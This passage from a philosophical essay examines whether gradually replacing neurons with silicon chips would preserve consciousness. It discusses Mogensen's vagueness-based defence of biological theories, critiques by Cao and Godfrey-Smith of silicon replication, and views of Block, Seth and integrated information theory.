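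Chalmers's reply is hard to reject if, as Searle thinks, brain processes cause mental states, because something in the patient's brain ought then to be causing the horror. Searle could say that neurons produce experience only when enough of them work together, so removing some affects what the rest can produce. That might explain why the patient loses his sight, but not why the surviving neurons, firing just as before, should now produce an accurate and articulate thought about going blind. Dennett's alternative, in which a dying observer shares the head with a newcomer, has the same problem, because the dying observer's thoughts would also need brain processes and none are available.

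However, Chalmers's reply only rules out that the patient would know what is happening to him. His experience could still fade without his noticing, like Joe's in the fading qualia argument. Some defenders of biological views accept this possibility. Mogensen's leading example is Ned Block, who denies that conscious people must be able to judge their own experience accurately whenever their reasoning is in order. Mogensen aims to show that someone who thinks experience needs neurons doesn't have to accept that a patient like Joe is possible.

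### When it is unclear whether something is a brain

On the biological theory Mogensen has in mind, consciousness *is* a certain functional organization of neural tissue, much as water is the liquid phase of H<sub>2</sub>O. This would imply that chips could have the organization of a conscious brain without being conscious, just as another liquid could be clear and drinkable without being water.

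He combines this with the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's description of conscious experience as involving synchronized activity across the brain, which binds distant groups of neurons into a single assembly. (Dehaene himself sees no reason why a simulation of the relevant architecture should not be conscious.) If the vivid experience of watching the basketball game is one particular brain-wide pattern, then that pattern stays the same as chips replace neurons, and only the material changes. The pattern never changes to the one for seeing a dimmer game or hearing a quieter crowd. But it becomes less and less clear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity, because there is presumably no exact proportion of neurons at which a mixture of cells and chips stops being a brain.

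Mogensen illustrates this with a bronze statue of Aristotle. Admirers replace tiny pieces of it with gold, keeping its shape, until no bronze is left. At some stage it is indeterminate whether a bronze stands on the pedestal, and therefore whether a bronze of Aristotle does, but there is never a bronze of Plato there. In the same way, a patient with half his brain replaced by chips is a borderline case of someone with the original, vivid experience, but he is definitely not having any other. It is therefore indeterminate whether he is having any experience, and once more chips are added, he definitely has none.

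Mogensen agrees with Chalmers that the fading qualia argument doesn't rely on the assumption behind the puzzle of the heap. Chalmers accepts a range of cases between vivid and faint experience. Mogensen proposes a different range, between cases where it is true that the patient has the vivid experience and cases where it is false.

Mogensen makes the proposal precise with supervaluationism, a theory of vague language. A vague term such as "brain activity" can be made exact in many acceptable ways, called permissible sharpenings. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. On one version of the theory, a statement has a higher degree of truth if it is true on more sharpenings.

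Suppose the line between brains and non-brains could reasonably go at any whole percentage of silicon from 40 to 60. That gives 21 sharpenings, or ways to make the line precise. If the line is at 50, a system with up to 50 per cent silicon still counts as a brain.

| Statement | Sharpenings on which it is true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The patient with 30% silicon has the vivid experience | 21 of 21 | True |
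| The patient with 50% silicon has it | 11 of 21 | Neither true nor false |
| The patient with 70% silicon has it | 0 of 21 | False |
| The patient with 50% has it and the patient with 51% does not | 1 of 21 | Not true |
| At some step or other the experience is lost | 21 of 21 | True |

It isn't true of any two particular neighbours that the experience vanishes between them, so in that sense it doesn't vanish suddenly. Nor does anybody definitely have a faded experience while believing that it is vivid. On every sharpening, Joe either has the full experience and is right to call it vivid, or has no experience and so nobody is there to be mistaken. He may still say, wrongly, that he is definitely conscious. This doesn't worry Mogensen, because anyone who denies that Robot is conscious already accepts that a machine could wrongly say the same thing. Chalmers's principle about accurate self-knowledge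 is based on observation of conscious people, and we have no agreed examples of people who are neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious.

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that Joe's experience has the same quality as the original but there is less of it, just as there is less pain in the world when fewer people are in pain. Mogensen points out that this leaves the end of the series unexplained. If shrinking the quantity always preserves the quality, Robot is conscious after all. If the experience ends at the last step, it disappears suddenly.

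### Whether consciousness can have borderline cases

Many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, feel that there must always be a definite answer to whether someone is conscious. Searle compared consciousness to an on/off switch in the book where he described the runaway voice, so he can't adopt Mogensen's defence.

If a statue is half gold and half bronze, someone who knows where all the gold and bronze is knows everything there is to know about it, and the only question left is whether to call it a bronze. They object because, when a patient whose brain has been half replaced says his head hurts, whether he is in pain seems to be more than a choice of words.

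Mogensen replies that philosophers have offered few arguments for the feeling that consciousness has no borderline cases, and that those arguments face serious challenges. He adds that humans descend from single-celled organisms through a very long series of small changes, so a sharp boundary between the last unconscious ancestor and the first conscious one would not be credible. The alternatives are that everything is conscious or that nothing is. Finally, what counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so insisting that consciousness has no borderline cases is close to assuming that consciousness isn't brain activity, which is the point in dispute.

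The appeal to evolution counts against anyone who wants a sharp line, but it may not be quite enough for Mogensen's argument. A borderline case in evolution would presumably be a simple animal whose experience, if it had any, would be slight. Joe is a borderline case between detailed, noisy, brightly coloured experience and none at all. Someone could accept that it is unclear whether a very simple creature feels anything and still be unable to make sense of Joe's condition.

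### Losing a vivid experience all at once

Epistemicists deny that vague statements can be neither true nor false. They think that words such as "brain" have exact boundaries which we can't discover. If they also accept the biological theory, they must say that replacing one particular neuron takes the patient from vivid experience to none. Supervaluationists have a milder version of the same problem, since their theory implies that the experience is lost at some step or other.

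Chalmers thinks that such a loss would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know. Nir Aides offers some counterexamples in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*. If someone cuts through a rope one fibre at a time, the rope eventually gives way and the vase hanging from it crashes to the floor. Light can knock an electron out of a metal only if the light's frequency is above a threshold, although frequency varies continuously. The vase is a weak counterexample, because it passes through every height on its way down, and Chalmers's point was that sudden changes of this sort contain intermediate stages. The electron is a better one, since it either leaves the metal or doesn't.

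Mogensen discusses another attempt, by Sebastián and Martínez (2024). They imagine that the vividness of experience, *H*, changes over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*<sup>3</sup> − *H*<sup>5</sup>,

where *L* corresponds to the number of active neurons. When *L* is 0, vividness can settle at 1. As *L* falls to −0.25, the level at which it settles drops only to about 0.71. Below that value of *L*, no positive level can hold, and vividness runs down to zero. Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think that experience follows such an equation. He adds that *H* still passes through every value on its way to zero, so the model doesn't contain a true jump.

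He prefers an analogy with writing. Imagine that someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in pencil over and over, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence on the paper. The writing gets fainter, but as long as there is a sentence at all, it still describes the socks as bright yellow. The marks are the vehicle of the message, and a vehicle can deteriorate a great deal without changing the content it carries. There is nothing mysterious about one more slight reduction in pressure then removing both vehicle and content.

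Mogensen suggests that the patient's experience might behave in the same way, representing bright uniforms and a loud crowd until the vehicle becomes too degraded to represent anything. This would also explain why Joe notices nothing. When we try to attend to our experience of a blue sky, we mostly attend to the blue of the sky. If we know our experiences chiefly through what they represent, a patient whose experience keeps representing the same bright scene is unlikely to detect that the vehicle is wearing out.

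The analogy removes some of the arbitrariness, since it shows how a gradual process can end in an abrupt loss of content. But it depends on a distinction between faintness and content that is much clearer for sentences than for experiences. We can see that pencil marks are faint without reading what they say. It is less clear what it would mean for an experience to become fainter while everything in it seemed as bright as ever. Someone who thinks an experience is just how things seem will say the idea is meaningless.

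Mogensen also has a good answer to Chalmers's remark that sudden loss would let surgeons switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping one neuron for its replacement and back. Some researchers think that ordinary experience already comes in separate frames with gaps between them. If so, we wouldn't expect to notice the gaps, because we wouldn't be conscious during them.

### Replacing the visual neurons first

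The surgeons could replace the neurons in any order. Suppose they start with all the neurons that encode visual information and leave the others alone. If experience is brain activity, it is natural to think that the patient definitely still hears the crowd and feels his headache, but definitely no longer sees anything. Yet he keeps praising the red and yellow uniforms. He is then a conscious, rational person who is completely wrong about whether he can see, so Chalmers's argument works again.

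Mogensen therefore needs a further assumption, which he calls neural holism. A person's total experience at a given moment includes sights, sounds, pains and so on. According to neural holism, the activity that encodes the sounds is conscious only as part of a brain-wide pattern that binds all the information together. This means the half-silicon patient can't lose only the visual part of the experience. If the pattern in him still counts as brain activity, he has the whole of the original experience, including the sight of the uniforms. If it doesn't count, he has none of it, and if it is indeterminate whether it counts, it is indeterminate whether he has any of it.

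Mogensen explains why this does not imply that people who go blind through damage to the visual cortex lose their other senses as well. Their remaining neurons form a brain-wide pattern that contains no visual information but is entirely neural. In the patient with chips, visual information still contributes to the pattern, but silicon carries it.

On this theory, a patient with perfect chips throughout the visual cortex could go on seeing exactly as before, provided that enough living brain remained for the activity as a whole to count as brain activity. In the same way, a bronze statue with one gold finger is still a bronze statue. So even if engineers built such a prosthesis and we somehow knew that the patient's sight was unchanged, Mogensen's biological theorist would have no reason to give up the claim that an all-silicon brain feels nothing.

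Holism is the easier of Mogensen's two assumptions to challenge. He thinks it is hard to reject borderline cases of consciousness without begging the question against biological theories, but that anyone can reject holism without begging that question, because a biological theory doesn't imply it. He derives neural holism from a view about experience itself, on which the parts of a total experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. This view helps explain why a person's experiences at any one time are unified, and Chalmers accepts it, with some caveats. It also fits theories such as Dehaene's, which tie consciousness to information shared across the brain.

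Victor Lamme's theory does not fit Mogensen's defence of the biological view. Lamme holds that local activity at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience, whatever is happening elsewhere. If he is right, experience is assembled from parts that are each conscious on their own, and the patient whose visual neurons were replaced first is again a problem for the biological view. Block, the best-known defender of a biological view, accepts a theory much like Lamme's, so he can't easily use Mogensen's defence.

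But Mogensen argues that Lamme's theory doesn't help Chalmers much. If local activity is enough for experience, a healthy person might have experiences that the rest of his brain can't access and that he therefore can't report. This undermines the premise that rational people can generally judge their own experience. So philosophers who accept holism can't use the fading qualia argument against biological theories, and those who reject holism on Lamme's grounds weaken one of the argument's premises. Mogensen grants that there may be a way to avoid both problems. Geoffrey Lee, for example, has argued against holism without relying on a local theory.

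The half of this dilemma that relies on Lamme seems weaker. His theory makes it likely that a person can have some visual experience that never becomes available for report. But it would take more than that theory to make it believable that a person could attend closely to a red shirt, insist that he sees it vividly, and have no visual experience.

### The prediction of depersonalization

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, reject the framework that Mogensen and Chalmers share. Their "biological idealism" holds that experience is fundamental and that physical things are how it appears from outside. On this view, a conscious subject appears as a living body, because only a living thing continually makes its own parts and maintains its own boundary. A chip can copy everything a neuron does to its neighbours, but it isn't part of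 this living process, so replacing the neuron with a chip removes part of the subject.

They predict that gradual replacement would cause depersonalization, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves and their bodies. The patient's thoughts would feel more and more mechanical or foreign until only a "speaking automaton" was left, though his behaviour would stay the same throughout.

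This patient resembles Searle's, and Chalmers's objection applies to him too. If he finds his thoughts foreign, he is in a new mental state, but nothing in his remaining neurons has changed to correspond to it. Idealism doesn't avoid this objection, because Bekkers and Ciaunica say that firing neurons are the outward appearance of mental processes, so a new feeling of foreignness ought to appear as new activity in the remaining neurons.

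Their account also predicts the result that they say would count against it. They call their view falsifiable because a patient might behave and describe himself just as before after complete replacement by silicon, which would be evidence against it. But they suppose that the chips preserve his behaviour perfectly, and describing oneself is a kind of behaviour. If a real patient complained that his thoughts felt foreign, his speech would have changed, and the obvious explanation would be that the chips were not working exactly like the neurons.

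### Whether an artificial limb is a fair comparison

Bekkers and Ciaunica look for support in studies of people with artificial limbs, which they describe as a mild analogue of what they predict for the brain. They cite four findings:

- Between 90 and 98 per cent of amputees have a vivid phantom limb, which is often painful and can last for decades.
- Successful users of artificial limbs come to feel the limb either as part of the body or as a tool, but all of them found it unnatural at first. One described it as "fitting a dead thing to your live body".
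- Amputees can come to feel that a rubber hand is their own, but only when experimenters match the touches they see with the touches they feel.
- Bionic arms work better, and produce more natural brain activity, when surgeons have redirected the patient's own nerves to connect with them.

They conclude that replacing biological parts affects experience, and that people accept an artificial part to the extent that living tissue connects them to it.

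The findings fit a functionalist conclusion at least as well as that one. An ordinary artificial limb sends back far less information than an arm does, so a functionalist would also expect it to feel strange. The redirected nerves improve signaling in both directions, and they have to be living because the rest of the patient's nervous system is. The rubber hand is hard for biological idealism to explain, since it is lifeless and people still come to feel that it is theirs when the touches are timed correctly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need an artificial limb that sent the nervous system exactly the signals a natural one sends. If the user still complained that it felt dead, something in his brain would have to be causing the complaint, which would be evidence that the signals had differed after all.

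An amputee whose artificial limb feels foreign also differs from the patient with chips, whose experience is supposed to fade. The amputee is fully conscious and can tell a researcher that he feels as if a dead thing is attached to him. That feeling is itself an experience, and nothing in these studies suggests that it is a step towards having none. Phantom limbs don't suggest that experience fades when tissue is lost either, since the amputee still feels a limb that no longer exists. Sunday Grève and Yu use artificial limbs to argue that a machine can be part of what constitutes consciousness, while Bekkers and Ciaunica use them to argue the opposite. Evidence from artificial limbs can't settle this disagreement, because both sides agree that the amputee has a living brain, and all the experience may be there.

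### What each version costs

Searle can claim that the patient is horrified only if he allows thoughts that correspond to no particular process in the brain, which is hard to reconcile with his view that brains cause minds. If he drops that claim, his view that consciousness is either on or off commits him to an abrupt loss somewhere in the series of replacements. Bekkers and Ciaunica face the same problem with the patient's horror and must also persuade people of idealism. They can't use Mogensen's solution either, because they treat being a subject as all or nothing.

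Block accepts that a thoughtful, attentive person could be wrong about nearly everything they feel. But if that is possible, a patient's sincere description of their experience is much weaker evidence, whether they say it has faded or that it hasn't.

Mogensen's version avoids all of this and seems the most defensible, though it gives no positive reason to think that experience needs neurons. It shows only that people who already think so can answer the fading qualia argument. Its oddest consequence is that, if a patient with a half-silicon brain needed an operation on his leg, there might be no fact about whether it would hurt without an anaesthetic. Even a surgeon who knew everything about the patient's neurons and chips, and about how experience depends on them, could then not say whether he would feel pain.

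## The case that no silicon part could do everything a neuron does

Searle, Block and Mogensen's biological theorist are willing to suppose that the surgeons' chips do exactly what the neurons did. Other critics think this concedes too much. The philosopher Rosa Cao argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that what a brain does tightly limits what it can be made of, and that these limits probably rule out silicon.

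Cao challenges multiple realizability, the thesis that systems with very different physical make-ups can have the same kinds of mental state. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some psychological properties have different physical bases in different creatures. Cao treats this as an empirical conjecture, and thinks that forty years of neuroscience have made it less likely. She disputes that a chip could meet the condition set by organizational invariance, but not the principle itself.

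### What a chip would have to copy

Pylyshyn's chips keep the input-output function of each cell they replace. This assumes that everything important about a neuron shows up in what crosses its boundary, which the philosopher William Wimsatt named "interface determinism". The assumption would look harmless if neurons only added up incoming pulses and then fired or didn't, but they do much more, and some of what they do would be much harder than the rest for a chip to copy.

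Dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its signals, carry voltages that vary continuously. They can also produce local spikes that release transmitter nearby but, as Cao notes, rarely if ever affect the cell body or the axon, the fibre that carries the neuron's main output. One neuron may therefore contain several partly independent units. A chip could copy this if it had enough separate inputs and outputs in the right places. It would need far more wiring than Pylyshyn's description suggests, but not a different kind of hardware.

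Diffusing messengers such as nitric oxide are harder to handle. The gas passes freely through cell membranes, so it doesn't arrive at any particular point. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth takes up Cao's point that a silicon replacement would have to detect the gas at an infeasible number of places. It would also have to release the gas and allow it to reach the cells on the far side, but a solid chip would not let it through. Block points to gap junctions, direct openings between neurons through which many kinds of molecule flow. A living neuron on the other side needs the molecules themselves, so a digital message about them would not help. Engineers could perhaps add a reservoir and a pump, but then the part would no longer be just a chip.

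Neuromodulators such as dopamine and noradrenaline act over large areas of the brain. Responding to them is probably the easiest function for a functionalist to account for, because a sensor could measure their concentration and the chip could adjust its responses accordingly. To release them, the chip would again need a supply of chemicals.

Neurons also interact continuously with glia. Cao cites evidence that astrocytes, a type of glial cell, release a transmitter that affects neurons in slices of hippocampus, and that they directly control startle responses in fruit flies. Chalmers allows for this by replacing glia with chips as well. That might work in a finished silicon brain, but halfway through the operation some chips would still be next to living cells. Neurons grown in a dish develop unusual receptors because the growth factors around them differ from those in a brain. So if the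 chips didn't supply the growth factors that the old cells did, nearby neurons might change too, contrary to Chalmers's assumption that the remaining neurons work just as before.

Growth and pruning raise a similar problem. A chip can adjust an existing connection, or form a new one with another chip, by changing a stored number. But to make a new contact with a living cell, something would have to grow towards it. Cao counts a neuron's changes to itself as part of its output, since they alter how it will respond later. A chip that matched a neuron perfectly at first but lacked its rules for changing would soon become a poor match.

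Those difficulties ease as the silicon region expands, because fewer chips border on living tissue, but the difficulty with electric fields grows. The movement of ions across many membranes produces weak fields that may influence other neurons. A chip at the border could imitate the contribution of the neuron it replaced by driving a current into the surrounding fluid. But Chalmers's chips communicate with one another digitally, so the fields inside the silicon region would disappear unless engineers restored them with real currents or calculated their effect on every chip.

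Finally, a neuron keeps itself alive, and this affects its signals. Seth cites work by Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) which indicates that some spikes protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A chip would not need this protection, but neighbouring neurons would have received those spikes too, so the chip would have to calculate when the original neuron would have been in danger and fire then. It could then have the same effect on other cells without maintaining itself.

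None of these processes looks impossible to imitate on its own. The difficulty is to imitate all of them at once, in a part as small and fast as a cell. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. A calculation that is possible in theory can still be physically impossible in the time and space available. A functionalist will say that the chip only has to reproduce the proteins' net effect on neighbouring cells, without simulating every protein. That is a good answer wherever the net effect can be separated from the details, but Cao thinks that in brains it mostly can't.

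### Parts with many jobs

Engineers usually give a component one job and shield it from the rest of the machine, whereas evolution builds on whatever is already there, and later functions come to depend on incidental features of earlier ones. Wimsatt calls this generative entrenchment. For example, ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them, and dopamine affects blood flow as well as cognitive control. A replacement for such a part has to do all its jobs, including those nobody would have thought to list.

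Cao notes that a brain's greyish-pink colour is not one of its functions, yet plausibly no set of materials could together look green and do everything a brain does. A green duplicate would then be impossible, though not because being green would impair thinking. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) give the example of a human duplicate with silicon in place of carbon, which would breathe out sand in air like ours.

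The same entanglement can occur in silicon. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson configured reprogrammable chips with genetic algorithms, which vary designs at random and keep the ones that work best. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, which Thompson tried to overcome by evolving his circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. This supports Cao's account of how evolved systems come to depend on their materials. It also suggests that such dependence isn't special to living things. Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* makes a similar complaint, that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

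In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues from the physics of cells that the usual silicon candidates for a mind "will not do the same things" as a brain, so the two differ in function as well as material. A cell's working parts are a few nanometres across and sit in water, where water molecules hit each large molecule trillions of times a second. The cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Its activity also changes how it behaves afterwards, whereas engineers design computer components to change as little as possible through use.

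Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, replies that Godfrey-Smith's project fails, largely because of how metabolism divides into modules. If it does divide this way, a designer might be able to copy only the modules that affect signalling.

*Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022) argues that unavoidable trade-offs between energy and information count against the idea that minds are independent of their material. Seth makes a related point using the idea of mortal computation. An ordinary program is "immortal" because it can outlast any machine it runs on and gives the same result on the next one. Keeping it that way requires constant error correction, which uses energy. Seth argues that brains use too little energy to be doing this, so if they compute at all, their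 computations are probably inseparable from the tissue that carries them out. But this shows at most that a brain doesn't work like a conventional computer. A chip that wasted energy could still do a neuron's job, as long as its heat didn't damage nearby cells.

Seth also suggests making progress by measurement. People can build bridges without knowing quantum mechanics, because the finer details wouldn't improve their predictions about the bridge. Researchers have developed measures of how far a system has this property, known as causal or informational closure. Engineers design computers to guarantee it, but we can't assume that brains have it. If knowing a neuron's chemistry didn't improve predictions about the rest of the brain beyond those based on the neuron's electrical activity, a chip could safely leave the chemistry out. If it improved them a lot, Cao's case would be much stronger.

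### How close a copy would have to be

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in another material makes sense, because functional similarity comes in degrees. Timing is the simplest example. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the chip, or two parallel processes are slightly less well synchronized, the two systems do the same thing only at a coarse grain. Chalmers asks for a grain fine enough to determine behaviour, but behaviour can also be described coarsely or finely. A patient who raises her arm a millimetre higher or answers a fraction of a second later is doing the same thing only on a coarse description.

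He thinks this undermines both of Chalmers's thought experiments. In the gradual replacement, small differences accumulate, so experience could change a little at first and a lot later. In the switching experiment, changing from neurons to silicon would always cause a sudden difference in processing and behaviour, though it might take instruments to detect it.

Chalmers answered this argument in *The Conscious Mind*, and gave the same answer when Godfrey-Smith presented the argument in a talk. Neurons are noisy, so the result of any operation falls somewhere within a range, and a chip whose results stay within that range does as well as the neuron can reliably do. For copying our cognitive capacities, he says, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". Godfrey-Smith replies that this answer covers only one operation at a time. A neuron doesn't respond to the same stimulus in the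 same way twice, because its activity keeps changing the rules it follows. These changes compound, so a chip that stays within the range on each occasion could still drift away from what the neuron would have become.

A functionalist can say that the cell might have drifted too if the noise had been different. The chip's drift matters only if the cell could not have shown that kind of drift, and nobody has shown that it couldn't.

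Godfrey-Smith is surely right that no chip would be an exact duplicate, but that alone doesn't answer the case of Joe, the patient whose experience has faded halfway through the replacement. Suppose Joe's chips make him a few milliseconds slower to admire the red and yellow uniforms. If he has lost most of his experience of them and still sincerely insists that they look vivid, his case is hardly less strange than before. To escape the argument, Godfrey-Smith needs differences large enough to affect what Joe thinks and says about his experience. He does expect large differences, saying that as the operations proceed, both the workings of the patient's insides and the patient's behavior must change more and more. This makes his position easier to test than Searle's, since a patient with good chips throughout much of his brain who showed only trivial changes would count against it.

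He also acknowledges that refuting the familiar arguments for substrate independence doesn't show that biological details matter, and that a computer might still reproduce everything important. To show that the details do matter, he needs some reason to think a particular biological feature is involved in experience.

### Brain rhythms

The feature he proposes is the combination of two kinds of activity. Neurons signal to specific other neurons across synapses, while large populations of them also take part in slower, more diffuse electrical oscillations, which scalp electrodes can detect as brain waves. These oscillations come partly from ion movements too weak to make a neuron fire.

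Some of his evidence comes from fruit flies. In 2003 van Swinderen and Greenspan moved a shape through a fly's visual field and recorded a response in its brain at 20 to 30 cycles a second, as well as a slower wave. Reward affected the faster response but not the slower one, and the faster response was much weaker when the fly was in a sleep-like state. Grabowska and colleagues (2020) then showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates, so they could tell from the flicker in the brain activity which object a fly was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object, but the researchers linked the smaller one with reward by using light to activate a reward circuit in the fly's brain. The flies became more likely to attend to the smaller object, and their faster brain rhythm synchronized with its flicker.

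Godfrey-Smith thinks rhythms like these help explain why experience at any moment is a whole, with sights, bodily sensations and mood affecting one another, since many influences can act on one large pattern at once. In a more recent article, *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, he argues that artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce these rhythms.

The fly experiments link the rhythm to attention, but they don't show that the rhythm does anything that individual neurons couldn't do by firing without it, or that a fly's attention involves any experience. It also isn't obvious that an electrical device couldn't produce an electrical oscillation. Godfrey-Smith accepted in the 2023 talk that a suitable artificial system might not have to be alive or made of the same materials as a fly, though its hardware would have to be more like a nervous system than present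 computers are. So this argument is a much stronger objection to replacing the brain with an ordinary computer than to replacing it with some other kind of device.

### What the function leaves out, and what lies beneath it

Cao and Godfrey-Smith both remain functionalists of a sort. As Godfrey-Smith explains it, biological naturalism says that what a system is made of affects what it does. It doesn't say that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in whether they are conscious. He doesn't deny that a robot can really learn and perceive, in a coarse-grained sense. His view is therefore more modest than one described in Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, which holds that computers lack something they would need even for some crucial coarse-grained ability. Schwitzgebel does not find that view entirely compelling.

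In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block argues that theorists have neglected the possibility that consciousness requires the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations. He distinguishes computational processes, which are defined by their causal roles, from the "subcomputational realizers" that fill those roles, as a SelfAwarePatterns blog post, *Does consciousness require biology?*, explains. A chip might take over the role but lack the biological realizer. Long before, in an exchange with the philosopher Michael Tye, Block had mentioned several practical obstacles to copying a neuron. He put them aside and assumed that Chalmers's chips were possible, because his objection didn't depend on those obstacles.

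One objection is that a realizer might itself be computing at a finer grain. According to the same post, Block answers that at some lower level we reach something that isn't computational. That may be so, but it is equally true of a silicon chip, so he needs to explain why the bottom layer of a brain should produce experience and the bottom layer of a chip should not.

Block has suggested that the brain's constant conversion between electrical and chemical signals may matter to conscious experience. Godfrey-Smith, following the biologist Gáspár Jékely, proposes that brains work this way because a brain that relied on broadcasting chemicals would be slow, while a purely electrical one would be fast but would struggle to rewire itself through experience. On this explanation, the conversion is valuable for what it enables the brain to do. If it also matters to conscious experience, it may matter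 for the same reason, and Block's proposal would then be about function.

The physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed Block for the Mindscape podcast in January 2026, describes him as open to the idea that different chemical reactions could support consciousness if they carried out the same sort of physiology, so Block's view is not tied to carbon. Carroll contrasts him with Seth, who puts more weight on what physically does the computing.

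Seth uses both kinds of argument. He borrows from Cao and Godfrey-Smith to argue that silicon probably couldn't do what neurons do, and he also proposes that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. A brain could be very hard to copy for reasons unrelated to being alive, just as Thompson's chips were very hard to copy without being alive. Seth says the difficulties of replacing neurons challenge the assumption that silicon could support a mind but don't disprove it.

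In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic and Aru think that brains compute, but not by running a program that could be separated from the brain and run elsewhere. Closer To Truth quotes them as saying that "the substrate is the algorithm". Research in Estonia (2026) lists the features they have in mind: discrete events interact with continuous fields, processes at different scales affect one another without clean interfaces, and limits on energy shape how the system infers and learns.

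That slogan could mean that only brain tissue can carry out the brain's algorithm, which is a claim about function, like Cao's. Or it could mean that the tissue would matter even if something else did the same work. Campero and colleagues, Aru among them, show how easily people can confuse such claims. Their example is the criticism that neuroscientists pay too much attention to spikes and too little to everything else in the brain. This could mean that the chemistry itself matters to consciousness, that the brain's processes have to be analogue, or that the computation is too complex for a digital machine to finish in a reasonable time. It could also be just advice about which algorithms to try, which is no objection to digital consciousness.

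The readings differ over what successful engineering would prove. If somebody built a part from any material that did everything a neuron does, down to the smallest detail that made a difference, Cao and Godfrey-Smith would have no objection left, but Block could still ask about the processes underlying its behavior.

### Electronic neurons

Engineers have already made electronic neurons that can work alongside living ones. Szücs and colleagues (2000) wired some into the small circuit of nerve cells that generates a rhythm in the lobster. Abu-Hassan and colleagues (2019) fitted solid-state neurons to the electrical behaviour of rat cells. Both studies show that a circuit can stand in for a cell's electrical signalling, which is the part of a neuron's work that Pylyshyn had in mind. They don't show whether a circuit could also handle diffusing gases, growth factors and new connections.

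Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) asked how deep an artificial neural network has to be to match one detailed model of a cortical neuron. Even a single cell required a deep network, which is evidence against the old picture of the neuron as a simple switch. However, the target was itself a model, so even a perfect match would have reproduced only what the modellers had put in.

Cao can accept such results. She is agnostic or even optimistic about copying very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's properties matter there. Keeping a rhythm going in a prepared circuit is one such capacity. She doubts that the same can be done for all the states and processes that make up a person's mental life outside the laboratory, and no experiment on one or two cells bears directly on that.

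### Replies, and what they cost

Organizational invariance is a conditional principle, so functionalists can concede that silicon isomorphs are impossible and still hold that organization is what counts. But they could not then use the principle to argue that Thesea stays conscious.

Most defenders of silicon replacement will prefer to add the missing processes to the specification of what the silicon must do. In *Reality+*, Chalmers says that if a physical process makes a difference to how the brain functions, "it will be simulated". *Can artificial systems become conscious?* says more generally that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function. On this reply, nitric oxide and every growth factor are just more variables to simulate. A simulation of an entire brain would not even need to supply molecules to living neighbours, because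 it would have none. Whether it would have the brain's causal organization is a separate dispute.

The reply becomes less attractive as the list grows, because functionalists wanted to explain how creatures unlike us could share our mental states. Cao quotes William Lycan's remark that "neuron" can be as much a functional description as "pain", and she observes that a very fine-grained functionalism leads towards the view that only brains like ours have minds like ours. For example, if experience requires an organization that includes the way each cell handles its own waste, very little besides a brain will have that organization.

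So there is good reason to look for a coarser grain of description. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares the brain's functions to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air in it constantly changes. Living systems keep doing the same things despite constant disturbance from inside and out. A person's neurons never respond in quite the same way twice, yet she still recognizes her kitchen every morning. If the brain can tolerate so much variation, a chip that varied within the same limits ought to be good enough. This seems the best answer to Cao, although she doubts that descriptions at this middle level will fit systems made of other materials.

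This answer creates a problem for anyone who argues from existing prostheses. They already have to compare function at a coarse grain, because no existing device matches the tissue it replaced in fine detail. But a coarser comparison leaves more room for two systems to share a function and differ in experience.

Block described a possible case to Carroll. The eye has three types of colour-sensing cone, two of which are mainly responsible for telling red from green. One inherited form of colour-blindness puts the first type's pigment in both, and another puts the second type's pigment in both. A person who inherited both defects would have the two pigments swapped. Geneticists can calculate that such people exist, and they would behave much like everybody else and not know they were unusual. If certain assumptions about how the cones connect to the rest of the visual system are right, red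 things look to them the way green things look to other people, but nobody has been able to test those assumptions.

The swap changes the fine-grained organization, because a ripe tomato excites a different set of cones, so this isn't a counterexample to Chalmers. But a researcher who checked only whether these people could sort fruit and obey traffic lights would conclude that their eyes worked like anyone else's. The speech test that the girl with the cochlear implant passed also checked only what she could do.

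## The case that the device's physical structure matters, not the function it computes

Two devices can pass the same test even though their parts affect one another in different ways. Some theorists think this difference determines whether a device has any experience. They accept that a silicon brain might be conscious, but deny that running a program could make it so. The most developed view of this kind is integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi created. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, the theory ties consciousness to properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological.

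### How a system affects itself

The theory starts from experience and works back to the physical properties needed to account for it. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, list five features they think every experience has: it exists for whoever is having it, it is specific, it forms a single whole, it has definite limits, and it has a structure. They then look for a physical counterpart to each.

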